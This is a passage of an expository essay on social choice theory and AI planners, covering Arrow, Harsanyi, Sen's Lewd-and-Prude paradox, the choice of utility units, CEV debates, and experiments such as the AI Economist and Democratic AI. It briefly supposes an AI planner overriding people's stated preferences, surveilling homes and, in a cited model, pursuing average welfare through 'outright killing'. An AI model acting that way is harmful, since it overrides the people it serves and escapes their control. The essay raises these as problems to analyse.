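for every option *x* and every feasible amount *t*. Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities comparable if the same good is a unit for all of them. They prove that every smooth utility function has some unit, and that choosing a unit fixes a person's numbers except for an added constant.

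They then consider a planner that ranks options for every comparable profile, uses only comparisons of gains and losses, and satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. Such a planner must add up the utilities. Strong Pareto and anonymity are a little more demanding than Arrow's conditions of weak Pareto and no dictator. The proof closely follows the older one for planners that can compare gains and losses, but the older theorem assumed such comparisons, whereas here the shared unit justifies them.

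The strength of this reason depends on the choice of unit. Suppose Peter always thinks a loaf is worth three bottles of wine, and Paul always thinks a bottle is worth three loaves. If the unit is a loaf for each man, a bottle is worth 3 to Paul and a third to Peter, so the planner gives Paul all the wine, and the total is the same however the bread is divided. If the unit is a bottle for each man, a loaf is worth 3 to Peter and a third to Paul, so the planner gives Peter all the bread, and the total is the same however the wine is divided. Both planners are utilitarian and use a shared unit, but the first could give Paul everything and the second could give Peter everything. Caradonna and Raines say that their numbers don't measure how much anyone actually feels. A shared unit makes it consistent to add people's utilities, but that isn't enough to make it right.

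Everyone must benefit from more of a shared unit, so none exists if, at some option, no available change would benefit everyone. For example, a planner that considers only ways of dividing a fixed $90 million has no shared unit, because one group can gain only if another loses. To have one, it would also have to consider larger and smaller budgets.

The requirement still has practical consequences. Caradonna and Raines compare two reforms that raise the same revenue from three households, one by taxing a first good and the other by taxing a second. The richest household has twice the income of each of the others and spends 80 percent of it on the first good. A common method measures the losses in money at a fixed set of prices. On that measure, the losses total 1.55 if the first good is taxed and 1.31 if the second is, so the planner taxes the second. But these money measures have no shared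 unit. If the unit is instead a given percentage more of everything, the totals are 0.65 and 0.88, and the planner taxes the first. The richest household's losses count for less in this calculation because a dollar is a smaller percentage of what it has.

### Four options in three units

Caradonna and Raines list the possible units for people who rank lotteries by expected utility. If people's preferences are varied enough, the only possible units are two basic kinds and mixtures of them.

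- **A fixed shift of probability** from some outcomes to others. The planner then maximizes a weighted sum of expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the choice of shift determines the weights.
- **A proportional move away from the worst outcome**, which raises the probability of every other outcome by the same percentage. The planner then adds up the logarithms of people's gains over the worst outcome. That gives the same ranking as multiplying the gains together, so this is the Nash rule, with the worst outcome as its benchmark.

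The first kind includes relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave it an axiomatic basis in 1999. When everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, as with prizes of money, the common unit is a shift of probability from the worst outcome to the best.

An invented example shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Ann's and Bob's utilities come from their preferences over lotteries, and each is set to 0 for the option they both like least.

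| Option | Ann | Bob | Plain sum | Sum on 0–1 scales | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | **51** | 1.1 | 50 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 25 | **1.3** | 150 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 36 | 1.2 | **180** |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann's and Bob's preferences are the same under all three rules, but the plain sum picks option 1, relative utilitarianism picks option 2 and the Nash rule picks option 3.

Each method treats a different change as equally valuable to Ann and Bob. For the plain sum, one such change raises the chance of option 2 by 49 percentage points, taking 44 from option 4 and 5 from option 1. Ann and Bob each gain 4.85. For relative utilitarianism, one such change takes 16 percentage points from option 4 and gives 7 to option 1 and 9 to option 2. Ann gains 4.85 and Bob gains 0.97, and each gain is 9.7 percent of the distance between that person's worst and best options. For the Nash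 rule, one such change increases the chances of options 1, 2 and 3 by 10 percent each, which raises both expected utilities by 10 percent. There is no obvious reason to treat any one of these changes as the true measure of an equal benefit.

Caradonna and Raines describe all three methods as utilitarian, since each adds up utilities in a shared unit. However, a planner that follows the Nash rule is not the kind Harsanyi's theorem describes, because it picks option 3, and no positive weights on Ann's and Bob's numbers would make a weighted sum do so. A weighted sum picks option 1 if one of Bob's points counts for less than about 3.9 of Ann's, and option 2 if it counts for more.

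The Nash planner can also prefer a lottery to every option in it, which a planner that maximizes expected utility can never do. A one-in-three chance of option 1, with option 2 otherwise, gives Ann an expected utility of 26.7 and Bob 7. Their product is 187, higher than for any of the four options. Diamond's example was an argument for this kind of preference. Giving the treatment to Ann yields a product of 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin for it yields ½ × ½ = ¼, so the Nash planner tosses the coin.

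Relative utilitarianism meets Harsanyi's conditions, but its weights depend on the list of options. Suppose we add a fifth option, under which Ann has 0 and Bob has 20. Bob's scale now runs to 20, so his 1, 10 and 6 become 0.05, 0.5 and 0.3. Option 1 scores 1.05, option 2 scores 0.8, option 3 scores 0.9 and the new option scores 1. The planner doesn't choose Bob's new favorite, but adding it makes the planner switch from option 2 to option 1, which is much worse for Bob. Caradonna and Raines require independence, but they apply it to numbers already expressed in a unit. If the planner uses the best and worst options to choose the unit, those numbers already depend on other options before the condition applies.

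A planner could prevent this by fixing its reference outcomes in advance, as the QALY scale does with perfect health and being dead. A year in perfect health then counts the same for everyone, whatever else is on the list. This is also a decision about how to compare people, since someone who enjoys perfect health twice as much as another person gets no extra weight for it. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that when several units are available, the planner needs further economic or ethical grounds for choosing one. In the original example, Ann would choose the unit that leads to option 1, and Bob would choose the one that leads to option 2.

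## Sen's conflict between unanimity and individual rights

Even if Ann and Bob agreed on a unit of welfare, a planner that maximized total welfare might leave neither of them free to run their own life. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with a common complaint about majority rule, that it can override personal choices. If you prefer pink walls to white ones, society should let you have them, even if most of the community would prefer your walls white. Sen turned this idea into a very weak condition and proved that it conflicts with weak Pareto.

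Sen's condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each decide how society ranks at least one pair of options. If Ann decides the ranking of x and y, society ranks x above y whenever she strictly prefers x, and y above x whenever she strictly prefers y. Sen had in mind pairs whose options differ only in something private, such as the color of Ann's bedroom.

> No aggregation rule satisfies universal domain, weak Pareto and minimal liberalism and also keeps society's strict preferences free of cycles.

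The ban on cycles is weaker than Arrow's ordering condition.

### Lewd, Prude and the book

Sen's example has two men, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would get more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so.

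| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

1. By universal domain, the rule must handle this profile.
2. "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd does. By minimal liberalism, his preference settles the matter, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
3. "Prude reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Prude does. By minimal liberalism, society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
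4. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". By weak Pareto, society does too.

This is a cycle, so no outcome is best. A planner can't avoid the problem by picking an outcome without ranking all three, because Lewd's right rules out "nobody reads", Prude's right rules out "Prude reads", and unanimity rules out "Lewd reads".

The two protected pairs needn't share an option. Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a set of slides on Sen's paper, covers the other cases. If both people have the right to decide the same pair, their decisions contradict each other whenever they disagree. For pairs with no option in common, suppose Ann decides between a and b, and Bob decides between c and d. From best to worst, Ann ranks the options d, a, b, c and Bob ranks them b, c, d, a. Their rights put a above b and c above d. Both prefer b to c and d to a, so unanimity completes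 a cycle through all four options.

### Why welfare comparisons don't help

The contradiction arises within a single profile, so the proof doesn't need independence. The Borda count can't avoid it, and neither can a Bergson-Samuelson function if the actual population includes a Lewd and a Prude. Leaving some pairs unranked doesn't help, because the conditions require all three strict rankings.

The proof also applies when the planner knows more than people's rankings. Suppose the planner has fully comparable welfare numbers. Lewd gains 6 from reading the book and 10 from Prude's reading it. Prude loses 6 from reading it and 10 from Lewd's reading it.

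| Outcome | Lewd | Prude | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 10 | −6 | 4 | −6 |
| Lewd reads | 6 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that maximizes total welfare makes Prude read the book, while one that maximizes the welfare of the worst off lets neither man read it. If each man decided for himself, Lewd would read it and Prude wouldn't, but no planner that satisfies weak Pareto can choose that outcome while "Prude reads" is available. The planner that maximizes total welfare has a consistent ranking only because it overrides both men's rights. Its welfare numbers measure how much each man cares about the book, but not which choices are his to make. Sen (1999) suggested that resolving this paradox may require information other than welfare comparisons.

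Yew-Kwang Ng was more optimistic about cardinal utility. *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) argues that comparing how strongly people hold their preferences would solve the paradox of social choice. Since such comparisons are hard to make, Ng regarded liberalism as a partial solution. On this view, a planner should let you decide how to sleep because it can't easily measure how much you and everyone else care about it.

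Ng's argument works against Arrow's theorem, but it answers Sen only by redefining a right as a way of coping with ignorance about people's feelings. Suppose pink walls are worth 5 to you, and each of your thousand neighbors loses 0.01 from knowing about them. The neighbors lose 10 in total, so a planner that could measure all this would order you to paint your walls white, while Sen's condition would protect your choice however much the neighbors minded. On Ng's view, the better the planner gets at measuring people's feelings, the less reason it has to let them choose for themselves.

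A planner may also override people for their own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems that support human flourishing, leaves open the questions of when such a system may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing and who has the standing to define flourishing. A planner whose welfare numbers measured what was good for Prude, instead of what he wanted, might make him read the book even if Lewd didn't care.

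Economists and philosophers have argued about Sen's theorem for decades. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, Erasmo traces two main debates, one in 1971 that included Ng and another in 1996 that included Buchanan.

### Ignoring meddlesome preferences

Both men's preferences are meddlesome, since each cares more about the other's reading than about his own. If the planner ignores the welfare each man gets from the other's reading, "Prude reads" scores −6, "Lewd reads" scores 6 and "nobody reads" still scores 0. This reverses the planner's original ranking, and the top-ranked outcome now matches each man's preference about his own reading. But the planner has given up weak Pareto as Arrow stated it, because both men still prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads".

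Another version keeps weak Pareto and gives up universal domain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unanimity and minimal liberalism are compatible if the rule only has to work for suitably tolerant populations. Geist finds this restriction hard to justify when such a small and simple example violates it. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (2004) argues that supporters of Philip Pettit's republican theory can't easily adopt it, because on that theory you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. If Lewd can read in peace only because Prude happens to be tolerant, he still depends on Prude's goodwill.

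A planner that ignores meddlesome preferences has to know why people want what they want. Prude may be nosy, or, as Geist suggests, he may worry about how Lewd will behave after reading the book. That worry might be a legitimate concern about harm, but it could produce the same ranking and welfare numbers as nosiness. A planner that regulates private life in detail would have to question people about their motives or infer them from surveillance, which could be more intrusive than the meddling it was trying to prevent. It would also need a boundary between private and public matters, and people dispute where that lies. Many legislatures have treated drug use, homosexuality and pornography as public business.

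### Trading rights by contract

Perhaps Lewd and Prude could settle the matter themselves, since people can choose not to exercise their rights, as Gibbard pointed out in 1974. If both men insist on theirs, Lewd reads the book, which is Prude's worst outcome. If Prude waives his right not to read it, in return for Lewd's promise to leave it alone, both are better off. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a version of the story in which they agree that only Prude will read the book.

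If they make that agreement, it is hard to call the result illiberal, since each has used his right as he saw fit. But the table shows only their preferences, and Prude might think it wrong to bargain over what another man reads, even though he would prefer the result. A planner that assigned Prude the book because he would gain from the deal would be using his right for him without asking.

The deal is also hard to enforce. Once Lewd has handed over the only copy, Prude is better off not reading it, since he gets 0 instead of −6. Lewd can foresee this, so he has no reason to hand it over. If Prude can cancel the contract at any time, he will do so as soon as he has the book. A binding contract would require someone to check that he actually reads it.

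An ordinary court could hardly do this, but a planner with cameras in people's homes might. The same surveillance would let the planner enforce many other trades, including promises about religion, diet or friends. People could then sell their privacy piece by piece, and those with the least money would be under the most pressure to sell. Limiting which contracts the planner enforces would prevent this but would also block some trades that both parties want.

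### Rights that limit the options first

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights don't belong in a social ranking. People exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and the social ranking then applies only to the options that remain. Once Lewd has chosen to read the book and Prude has chosen not to, the planner has nothing left to decide about it. The planner can still rank the hospital, the schools and the rail line by adding up welfare.

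This avoids the cycle, but both men would still prefer "Prude reads", so the planner respects unanimity only among the options that rights leave open. For a planner powerful enough to regulate private life, this may be the most useful reply so far, because the planner isn't allowed to decide who reads the book and so doesn't have to find out what anyone thinks about anyone else's reading.

However, public decisions influence private ones. If the planner expects Lewd to read the book and the neighbors to be upset, it could close the library or heavily tax novels. Lewd would remain formally free to read, and the planner would have chosen only among public policies. Nozick's limits would therefore need to restrict indirect pressure as well as direct orders.

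AI designers can also limit the options first with welfare floors instead of rights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes how to maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities subject to a floor for each person. The floor might guarantee that nobody is worse off than under a randomly chosen model, or that nobody loses more than a small share of the most they could gain. Such floors protect people from large losses but don't necessarily protect their choices. If neither Lewd nor Prude may fall below −8, the planner must rule out "Lewd reads", the only outcome in which both men decide for themselves, because Prude would be at −10. Of the two remaining outcomes, "Prude reads" has the higher total.

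### Rights as permitted actions

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argued in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) that Sen's condition often misdescribes what a right is. Pattanaik and Xu retell the paper's main example in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (2006). Two people, here called Ann and Bob, each choose a white or a blue shirt. Ann wants their shirts to match, and Bob wants them to differ.

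| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Both white | Both blue | Ann white, Bob blue | Ann blue, Bob white |
| Bob | Ann white, Bob blue | Ann blue, Bob white | Both white | Both blue |

Ann and Bob choose their shirts at the same time, and neither knows what the other prefers. If both cautiously avoid their worst outcome, both wear white. Bob would rather have worn blue while Ann wore white, an outcome that differs from "both white" only in his shirt. If Sen's condition lets him decide between these outcomes, society must not choose "both white". But nobody has interfered with Bob, and it would be strange to say that he violated his own right by choosing a white shirt.

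If Ann and Bob each hope for the best instead, Ann wears white and Bob wears blue. The outcome has changed even though their preferences and options haven't, so no rule based only on preferences and options can describe the results of free choice. Rights over shirts can also conflict without weak Pareto. If each person settled every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own shirt, Bob's rights would rule out the two matching outcomes and Ann's would rule out the other two, leaving no permissible outcome.

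Pattanaik and Xu trace the difficulty to a consistency requirement. If Ann has only a white shirt and Bob knows it, he will wear blue, as Sen's condition requires. The condition also requires that an outcome rejected in this simple choice be rejected when Ann has two shirts. That requirement is reasonable for a planner choosing outcomes, but two people choosing separately have no reason to satisfy it. Pattanaik and Xu also point out that assigning a single copy of a book is already a planner's problem, because the two men can't both be free to read it.

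On the alternative account, a right is a list of actions a person may take in a game. The rules also specify what outcome follows from everyone's actions. Suppose there is a second copy of the book, so that each man can decide for himself whether to read it. The table gives Lewd's welfare first and Prude's second.

| | Prude reads | Prude doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lewd reads | 16, −16 | 6, −10 |
| Lewd doesn't | 10, −6 | 0, 0 |

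Whatever the other does, Lewd is better off reading and Prude is better off not reading. They end up with 6 and −10, though both would prefer 10 and −6. So although the new account fits people's idea of a right better, rights can still conflict with unanimity. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, note that the account was never meant to remove this conflict. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, identify which properties of a game produce it under several theories of how people will play.

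A planner bound by this account would have a list of things it may not do, even if it expected good results. Outsiders could check its actions against the list without knowing anyone's welfare. But Pattanaik and Xu argue that many rights also depend on motives. An employer may fire a worker, but not because of the worker's religion, so a list of permitted actions that ignores motives can't fully describe religious freedom. A planner might delay the building permits of everyone who read a certain book. Each delay could be a permitted action, and outsiders would have to know the planner's reasons to detect the violation.

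If rights are defined by a list of permitted actions, someone still has to decide what goes on the list. Sen objected in 1992 that "we must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'", because the important question is which actions they permit and why. Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate this with a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. If the company gives the smoker a right to smoke, he smokes and the non-smoker leaves. If it gives the non-smoker a right to clean air, nobody smokes and both stay. Both sets of rules are clear, but that doesn't show which one the company should choose.

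Suzumura and Yoshihara propose that society first choose the rules, by combining people's judgments about both the rules and their likely results, and then let everyone act within them. Choosing the rules is also an aggregation problem, to which they apply versions of the Pareto principle, independence and non-dictatorship. They prove that a suitable procedure exists under certain conditions. A planner that both wrote the rules and acted under them could write them to avoid almost any limit on itself.

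### Does every value besides welfare conflict with unanimity?

Sen's theorem concerns rights, but Kaplow and Shavell (2001) made a much broader claim in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. The claim covers rules that score social states using anything besides people's welfare, such as whether punishments fit crimes. Their argument assumes that a small change in the amount of some good that everyone wants changes the score only slightly.

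1. Take two states in which everyone has the same welfare but the rule gives different scores. Suppose a planner adds up welfare and gives a bonus of 1 for freedom to read. Two states give each of a thousand people the same welfare, but one has censorship, so it scores 1 less.
2. In the state with censorship, give everyone enough of the good to raise their welfare by 0.0005. Everyone now strictly prefers that state.
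3. Its score rises by only 0.5, so the planner still ranks it lower. This violates weak Pareto.

The bonus can be as small as you like, because the improvement in the second step can always be made smaller still. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must reject every such value. Sen's theorem can instead be read as a reason to doubt the Pareto principle. The better response seems to depend on why people agree. If everyone has already taken their own dislike of censorship into account and still gains, the planner needs a strong reason to refuse them. Lewd and Prude agree only because each wants to control what the other reads, so the planner has much less reason to defer to them.

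Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment on Kaplow and Shavell's paper, accepted the result for a society with a single profile but objected to its scope. Social choice theorists usually call a rule welfarist only if the same welfare numbers produce the same ranking in every society. A rule can be welfarist within each society and still use other information to vary the ranking between societies. The bread-and-wine function does this while respecting unanimity. Kaplow and Shavell would need further assumptions, including transitivity and independence, to rule out such functions.

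Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed with the objection but thought it didn't apply to the views they were criticizing. Someone who wants punishments to fit crimes cares about this within one society, and would not be satisfied if the principle affected only how different societies ranked the same welfare numbers. The same is true of someone who defends Lewd's right to read. A planner that respects unanimity can therefore use the bread-and-wine function, but it can't give a right independent weight in the way Kaplow and Shavell describe.

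The planner could avoid their result by giving up the assumption of small changes. If it ranked states by total welfare and considered rights only to break exact ties, it would never violate weak Pareto. But the more precisely it measured welfare, the fewer ties there would be, so rights would almost never affect what it did.

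## Which escape an AI that maximizes general welfare would have to take

Rights might keep a planner out of people's private lives, but it would still have to choose between the hospital, the schools and the rail line. The ways of avoiding Arrow's theorem suggest an argument by elimination about how it must do so:

1. The planner must always be able to choose, so it needs a social ordering.
2. It must take people as they are, so its rule must work for every profile.
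3. It must respect unanimity, so it must satisfy weak Pareto.
4. It must have no dictator.
5. It must not be swayed by options nobody would pick, so it must satisfy independence.
6. Arrow proved that no rule can do all this with people's rankings alone, and Sen proved that cardinal utilities don't help unless the planner compares them.
7. Therefore the planner must compare welfare between people.

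The theorems are proven, so the argument depends on the first five steps. Two of these are too strong, because a planner can choose without a full ordering, and it can ignore options nobody would pick even if it violates independence.

### Testing the premises

A planner with a partial ordering still has to choose among the options it leaves unranked, and however it does so becomes its real rule. Buchanan could welcome cycles in a legislature, but they would leave the planner with no best option. The planner could still find a best option if its strict preferences never formed a cycle, even if its ties weren't transitive. But this would give individual residents vetoes, so the argument needs a further premise that nobody may block everyone else.

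The planner could also pick a resident at random and follow that person's ranking. It can then always choose, it never goes against a unanimous preference, and every resident has the same chance of deciding. This method, called random dictatorship, doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's, but it also doesn't judge which option is better for general welfare. If one resident needs the hospital to survive and two would slightly prefer a park, the planner builds the park two times in three.

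The premise that the planner must take people's preferences as they are seems safe to keep. A planner that divides money among groups can't expect their preferences to fit along a single line. If it can persuade people to adopt preferences that are easier to combine, its designers have even more reason to insist on the premise.

Unanimity has exceptions, such as a duel that both men want because each expects to win. But dropping the condition altogether would help the planner very little. Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that a rule meeting Arrow's other conditions, apart from the ban on dictators, must fix the ranking of some pair of options in advance, follow a dictator, always reverse one person's preferences, or rank all options as tied.

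Independence is the weakest premise. Suppose the region's list also includes a smaller hospital, which every group ranks just below the full-sized one. With 3 points for first place and 0 for last, the Borda count now gives the hospital 6 points, the rail line 5, the schools 4 and the smaller hospital 3. Adding an option nobody would pick has broken the three-way tie. The planner can prevent this by removing every option that everybody ranks below the same other option before counting points. That restores the tie, and the planner still uses only rankings.

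The repaired rule satisfies the fifth premise as most people would understand it, but it violates independence. Splitting the rail line into two equally good routes still makes the schools win, because nobody prefers one route to the other and so the rule strikes out neither. The argument therefore doesn't quite prove its conclusion. A planner that produces an ordering must either compare people's welfare or let other options affect how it ranks a pair. The best-developed rules of the second kind, Fleurbaey and Maniquet's fair social orderings, compare people's bundles of goods rather than their welfare.

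### What the instruction already assumes

An AI told to maximize general welfare has less choice than this. If the region builds the schools instead of the hospital, each retiree loses 5, each parent gains 5 and each commuter loses 2. Nobody can say whether general welfare rises or falls without weighing the parents' gains against the retirees' and commuters' losses. A planner that refused to weigh them couldn't call any of the three projects an improvement on another.

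The instruction therefore already contains the comparisons that Arrow excluded, so his theorem doesn't show that it is incoherent. The difficulty is that too many coherent objectives fit the instruction.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put several of them into one formula for an AI that runs the whole economy. At each date, the AI's score is

*N*^ν *u*((*c*₁^μ + … + *c*ₙ^μ)^(1/μ)),

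where *N* is the number of people, the *c*s are their levels of consumption and *u* turns consumption into utility. (The full version also discounts the future and allows for the chance of extinction.) The number ν, between 0 and 1, sets how much the size of the population counts. The number μ, which is at most 1, sets how much the AI dislikes inequality, and lower values mean more dislike.

Growiec and Prettner match three settings of μ and ν to philosophers. With both at 1, the AI follows Jeremy Bentham and maximizes total welfare, which could lead to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. With ν at 0, it follows John Stuart Mill and maximizes average welfare. It would prefer a small population, which they say could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing". If μ also falls without limit, the AI follows Rawls and redistributes until everyone has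 the same amount. The more power the AI has to move resources and control population, the more these outcomes differ.

Even with a fixed population, the choice can depend on μ. If we put the region's welfare numbers in place of consumption, the hospital wins when μ is above about 0.56 and the schools win when it is below. The goal of maximizing general welfare doesn't determine which side of 0.56 μ should be on. The planner can still reject the rail line before anyone settles μ, because the schools beat it for every permitted value.

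### Eckersley's remark about Arrow

Eckersley traced Arrow's theorem to two constraints that "may not apply to AI systems". The first is that one person's preferences cannot be compared with another's. The second is the need for incentive compatibility, which means giving people no reason to lie about what they want.

He was right that comparisons would remove the difficulty, but they would do so for a ministry as well as a machine. An AI might have far more data about people's choices than any ministry, but more such data wouldn't answer Jevons's objection.

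Arrow's theorem is about how to combine people's true rankings, which it takes as given, so incentive compatibility is not one of its conditions. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem is about lying. The two are easy to confuse, and *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) does something similar when it lists cycles among the possible downsides of avoiding strategic voting.

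A planner that compares welfare may have an even worse problem with lying, because people can inflate the numbers they report, whereas in a ranking they can only change the order. The planner that adds up welfare builds the hospital, because its total is 17 and the rail line's is 13. If the commuters claim that the rail line is worth 13 to each of them instead of 8, its total rises to 18 and the planner builds it instead.

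### Arrow, Harsanyi and extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Better-informed people may still disagree, so the AI would have to combine their preferences.

*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, an anonymous 2013 post on LessWrong, argued that Arrow's theorem is an obstacle to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It answered the objection that human preferences are cardinal by citing a 1977 theorem by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler, which extends Arrow's result to cardinal utilities by adding a continuity condition. The author was reluctant to give up transitivity, because an AI with cyclic preferences would accept a series of bets it was sure to lose, but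 thought that weakening independence might be feasible.

In the most popular reply, a commenter called Qiaochu Yuan wrote, "Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem seems more relevant than Arrow." Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if the AI added up everyone's utility functions and ignored scaling. Another commenter, Nisan, explained that Kalai and Schmeidler gave the AI each person's utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero point, so it would have to put them on a standard scale before adding them. By their theorem, any way of scaling them either lets a small change in utilities change the result abruptly or lets the result change when the AI leaves out some outcomes. Relative utilitarianism had the second problem when adding a fifth option changed the planner's choice between Ann and Bob.

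The discussion soon turned to units. The writer Gwern warned of utility monsters, people whose utilities are so large that they outweigh everybody else's, and added that people would have an incentive to become one, much as they do to stuff ballot boxes. Yudkowsky agreed that the choice of scaling factor was the big issue. He wouldn't accept a deal that gave a paperclip-making machine a star's worth of paperclips for every small flourishing creature he gained, even if he came out ahead. He suggested scaling by the amount of matter each side's wishes affected, or holding an auction in which everyone had the same amount to spend.

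Yuan's reply linked to an earlier post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which argued that an AI that maximizes expected utility, but not a weighted sum of people's utilities, may make a choice that is worse for everyone. The post said that anyone who disliked adding utilities had "better learn to like it". Commenters pointed out that the argument assumes a fixed population. If the population can change, the AI or anyone else could gain by creating, removing or altering people to suit their own goals.

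One commenter also offered a possible counterexample to maximizing a weighted sum. Ann gets utility 1 if 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, Bob gets 1 if 90 percent becomes staples, and each gets 0 otherwise. Without an AI they would fight, and each would have a 30 percent chance of winning. A coin toss between the two outcomes gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both would accept an AI that tossed a coin. An AI that was certain to make paperclips would leave Bob worse off than fighting. But, as in Diamond's example, an AI that maximizes expected utility can't prefer the coin toss to both guaranteed paperclips and guaranteed staples.

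Another participant proposed tossing the coin first and then building an AI that served only the winner. The objector agreed that this would work but said such an AI wouldn't embody what the two of them jointly wanted.

Harsanyi's theorem was a good reply to the objection that CEV could not have a consistent objective. But the theorem does not determine the weights, so the participants ended up in the same dispute over units as Ann and Bob.

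### An AI that sets taxes

The designs of small planners that researchers have built show where the comparisons come from. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated world where workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more from each house, but the planner can't see their skill. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for every income bracket, and the simulation shares out the revenue equally. The workers and the planner learn by trial and error, so the planner has to cope with workers who adapt to its taxes.

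A worker with *C* coins who has done an amount *L* of labor has utility

(*C*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − *L*,

where a positive η makes each extra coin worth less than the last. The planner had one of two objectives. The first was an average of the workers' utilities, each weighted by the inverse of that worker's pre-tax income. The second was equality multiplied by productivity. In a world with four workers, the planner beat a standard tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez by 8 percent on the first objective and 12 percent on the second. An earlier version of the paper, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), puts the gains with ten workers at 2 percent and 8.6 percent.

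In the four-worker world, the planner learned an unusual tax schedule, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets on either side. High earners learned to lower their tax by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others. So people can still have a reason to mislead a planner that observes what they do instead of asking them.

The ranking of the ordinary tax systems depended on the objective. The Saez formula always beat a version of the US federal income tax on weighted utility, but the federal tax often won on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking depends on the chosen welfare function and on the simulation including all the ways workers respond.

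The second objective leaves out labor, so it doesn't measure welfare as the workers experience it. Tacchetti and colleagues describe productivity as total pre-tax income and equality as depending on how evenly income is spread. If a new tax led every worker to earn 11 coins instead of 10, but with so much extra labor that they would all prefer the old tax, the score would still rise. That violates weak Pareto, as Kaplow and Shavell would predict.

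The first objective uses utilities, which are easy to compare because the researchers gave every worker the same utility formula. A planner for real people would have no such formula. The simulation is good evidence that an AI can pursue a welfare objective in a complicated economy, but it assumes the comparisons between people's utilities.

### An AI that wins votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a welfare formula. They trained an AI at DeepMind to design a rule for sharing money that most people would vote for.

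Four people played an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a rule divided it among them. The researchers first collected data from human players and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then trained the AI to win the votes of these imitations, tested its rule on new people, and used the results to improve the imitations.

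In the final tests, people played under the AI's rule and a rival, then voted on which to play under again.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By how much each player put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By what share of their own coins each player put in | 54.5% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. It got 63.3 percent of the votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote they won. Its lowest share was 47.4 percent, against the liberal egalitarian rule when the starting amounts were most unequal, and that share is not reliably different from an even split.

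The chance of playing again under a rule equaled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly. With two options, this is a random dictatorship. But the AI's objective was to win votes, and votes about sharing money can in principle produce cycles. In a simulated tournament among a family of ordinary rules, no cycle appeared at the top, and no other rule could beat the liberal egalitarian one.

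The players' power to withhold money may help explain this. When Koster and colleagues trained a second AI on simulated players who only maximized their own returns, it learned to pay mainly the three poorer players. Real people in the richer position soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. In a vote between the two AIs' rules, the second AI's rule got only 42.8 percent. So the power to withhold money gave the richer player some protection from the majority, which a minority with nothing to withhold would not have.

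Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority and suggest changing the AI's objective to protect minorities. Somebody would then have to decide how much weight to give a minority's loss against the majority's gain, which is the question they had hoped to avoid. They also say that their results don't support "AI government", and that elected people should keep control of implementing policies.

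### From welfare floors to a model's settings

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) works out how to build a model from the comparisons. It cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximizing a weighted sum of people's utilities, and assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's measurable features.

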